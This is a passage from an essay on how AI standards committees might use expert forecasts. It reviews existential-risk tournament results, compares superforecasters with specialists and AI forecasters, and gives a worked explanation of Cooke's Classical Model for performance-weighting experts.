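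A standards working group that meets for three years on one subject has better conditions for persuasion than the tournament did, but the tournament's results are still a reason not to rely on discussion alone. Some participants spoke to the organisers again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and mostly kept their old estimates. A committee could ask each side at the start what finding would change its estimate, and have evaluators look for it.

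### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 individual questions had answers. They included four about how well AI would perform on tests. Three were about scores on benchmarks for competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual outcomes were, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

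| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The specialists came closer on all four questions, but this is weaker evidence in their favour than it might seem, because all four results largely reflected the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models.

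The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists expect more progress than outsiders do, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. If so, their better AI forecasts don't show that they understood AI much better.

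Across all the questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

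Earlier studies had similar results. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review, found surprisingly few good comparisons of experts with generalists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The review also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure was for the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, not for individual superforecasters.

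For near-term questions with measurable answers, a standards body should give skilled generalists about as much weight as specialists. For example, to decide how soon to revise a hacking test, it may need to know when models will complete 90% of the tasks. It could take the median of a mixed group's forecasts and publish it beside a simple extrapolation of the trend. If the two differ by a year, the group should have to explain why. Generalists earn this weight through their forecasting records, so it doesn't extend to a columnist who has never made a checkable forecast.

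### From next year to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accuracy on short-term forecasts correlated with views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-term results gave little reason to trust either the 3% or the 0.38%. With only 38 questions, the institute could have missed a weak correlation, and the next set of questions will not be resolved until 2030.

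There are good reasons to expect accuracy not to carry over. Someone forecasting next year's hydrogen price can start from this year's and will soon learn of any mistake, whereas someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no past rate to start from. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could forecast events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, but the forecasts for 2100 were made 78 years ahead.

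Time won't settle the dispute either. If AI has not killed everyone by 2100, the people who said 0.38% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and those who said 3% will have given it 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so our survival would barely favour the superforecasters. (If AI does kill everyone, nobody will be checking.)

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought that tournament participants would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this. A committee that needs such estimates should at least ask for them in both formats and compare the answers.

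On long-term risk, then, neither group's record justifies relying on its estimate alone. The committee should publish both estimates with the reasons for them, especially if they fall on opposite sides of its risk limit. An average would hide that the decision depends on which group one believes.

Accurate short-term forecasting gives nobody extra authority over policy. A forecaster might correctly predict that a rule will delay ten products and prevent two serious accidents, but have no special insight into whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The prediction would still be very useful, because policymakers need conditional forecasts (forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a particular action) more than most other kinds.

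AI may soon supply many of these forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AI may still be weaker at conditional forecasts. The institute tested it on them about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

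A committee can now get a good forecast of next year's benchmark scores from AI models without giving up a seat. Breadth of knowledge is now a better reason to seat a human generalist. The committee would want forecasts from several companies' models, because a developer has a stake in what its own model predicts about regulation.

The institute also still surveys people through a newer panel, which began with 339 experts and answers questions roughly once a month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat of a question that the panel had answered in the summer of 2025. Regular questions that resolve early give participants feedback that the 2022 tournament mostly lacked.

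### Cooke's method

The tournament compared two groups, but a committee could instead score each person and give the better judges more weight, whichever group they come from. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, developed a method for doing this, which he calls the Classical Model. Governments and scientists have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

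Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the committee cares about and can't answer from existing data. The calibration questions come from the same field, and their answers are unknown to the experts but known to the analyst, or soon will be. For every question, the expert gives three values, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the true answer.

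For example, an analyst might ask an expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the number of hacking tasks, out of 200, that a new model will complete. Answers of 40, 70 and 120 divide the possible results into four ranges: below 40, 40 to 70, 70 to 120, and above 120. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle ranges and 5% in the highest.

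Now suppose two experts have each answered ten calibration questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

For each range, the analyst multiplies the actual count by the natural logarithm of the actual count divided by the expected count. An empty range contributes zero. The analyst then adds up the results and doubles the total to get a statistic that grows as the actual counts move away from the expected ones.

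Expert A: 2 × [5 ln(5/4.5) + 5 ln(5/4.5)] ≈ 2.1

Expert B: 2 × [3 ln(3/0.5) + 3 ln(3/4.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 2 ln(2/0.5)] ≈ 10.6

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert A scores about 0.55 and Expert B about 0.014. Expert B was far too confident, since half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Expert A's ranges contained every true answer. We would expect one miss, but a perfectly calibrated expert would have none about a third of the time.

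Expert A could have done this just by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's probabilities are more concentrated. Halving the width of the 90% ranges roughly doubles this score.

An expert's weight depends on their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score. If Expert B's answers are twice as informative as Expert A's, the products are 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for Expert A and 0.014 × 2 = 0.028 for Expert B, so Expert A gets about 95% of the weight. Calibration usually matters more than informativeness because it varies much more between experts. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best.

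The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities for each possible answer. Averaging their ranges instead would be a mistake. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which both of them think is almost certainly wrong.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with giving everyone the same weight in 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights scored better in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. Reusing the questions favors performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies.

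In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. About three quarters of the individual experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so credentials alone were a poor guide to which experts could judge their own uncertainty.

Critics had doubted whether the advantage of performance weights would hold on new questions. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage using this method on 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

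Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another thinks 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight. Their combined forecast for the removed result, tails, is then only 32%. This is a good objection to Clemen's method, but it doesn't show that performance weights are better.

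Other critics worried that differences between experts might just be luck. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, so most panels probably contained people who were reliably better than others.

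The choice of measure is a more serious problem. The usual comparison multiplies calibration by informativeness, the same product that performance weights are designed to maximise. On new questions, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights scored higher overall because their forecasts were much more informative. A committee that mainly fears an unpleasant surprise might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce. Cooke also co-wrote both evaluations of his own method, although the data are public.

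Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle values was 533, but combining their probability distributions gave a middle value close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such estimates, the typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. By that measure, a committee can get about three quarters of the improvement without scoring the experts.

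### What a standards body would need

Suppose a committee wants to know how much a model would increase a novice's chance of carrying out a serious cyberattack, and no direct study exists. It could ask twelve people, including evaluators, security engineers, forecasters and someone from an advocacy group. It would need ten or more calibration questions that resemble the target question, such as how many of 50 volunteers will finish a supervised hacking exercise with the model's help, or how many hours a professional will need for the same exercise.

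The evaluators could run these exercises after everyone submits their answers. Using old results would be cheaper, but a developer's engineer might have seen them in an internal report. The questions must also be recent, because someone who understood last year's models well may be wrong about this year's.

The committee would also need an analyst. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Cooke and colleagues think finding a qualified analyst is the hardest part. The analyst must be comfortable with probability and able to explain the method to people who aren't. They recommend interviews, or a meeting followed by individual answers, and advise against sending a questionnaire to a long list of experts. This would be too much work for every clause, but reasonable for a few numbers the standard depends on.

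Whoever writes the calibration questions has a lot of influence. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, researchers weighted 20 experts by their answers to 16 questions, then recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. A developer that could choose three questions might therefore be able to choose which expert gets all the weight. The committee should agree on the questions before anyone answers them, and publish the equally weighted forecast beside the performance-weighted one.

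The method has the same limit as the tournament when the target is a catastrophe. Every calibration question must have an answer soon, so the scores would measure skill at short-term questions, and the committee would have to assume that this skill carries over to forecasting catastrophes. The method is much better suited to the hacking exercise than to estimating the chance of extinction by 2100.

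This weighting method can't weigh values, because there are no calibration questions about how much risk people should accept. Suppose Expert A would accept a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and Expert B would accept only 1%. If the committee averaged these limits using the weights from the earlier example, it would get about 9.6%. Expert B's limit would have almost no effect on the result because Expert B gave overconfident answers to ten technical questions.
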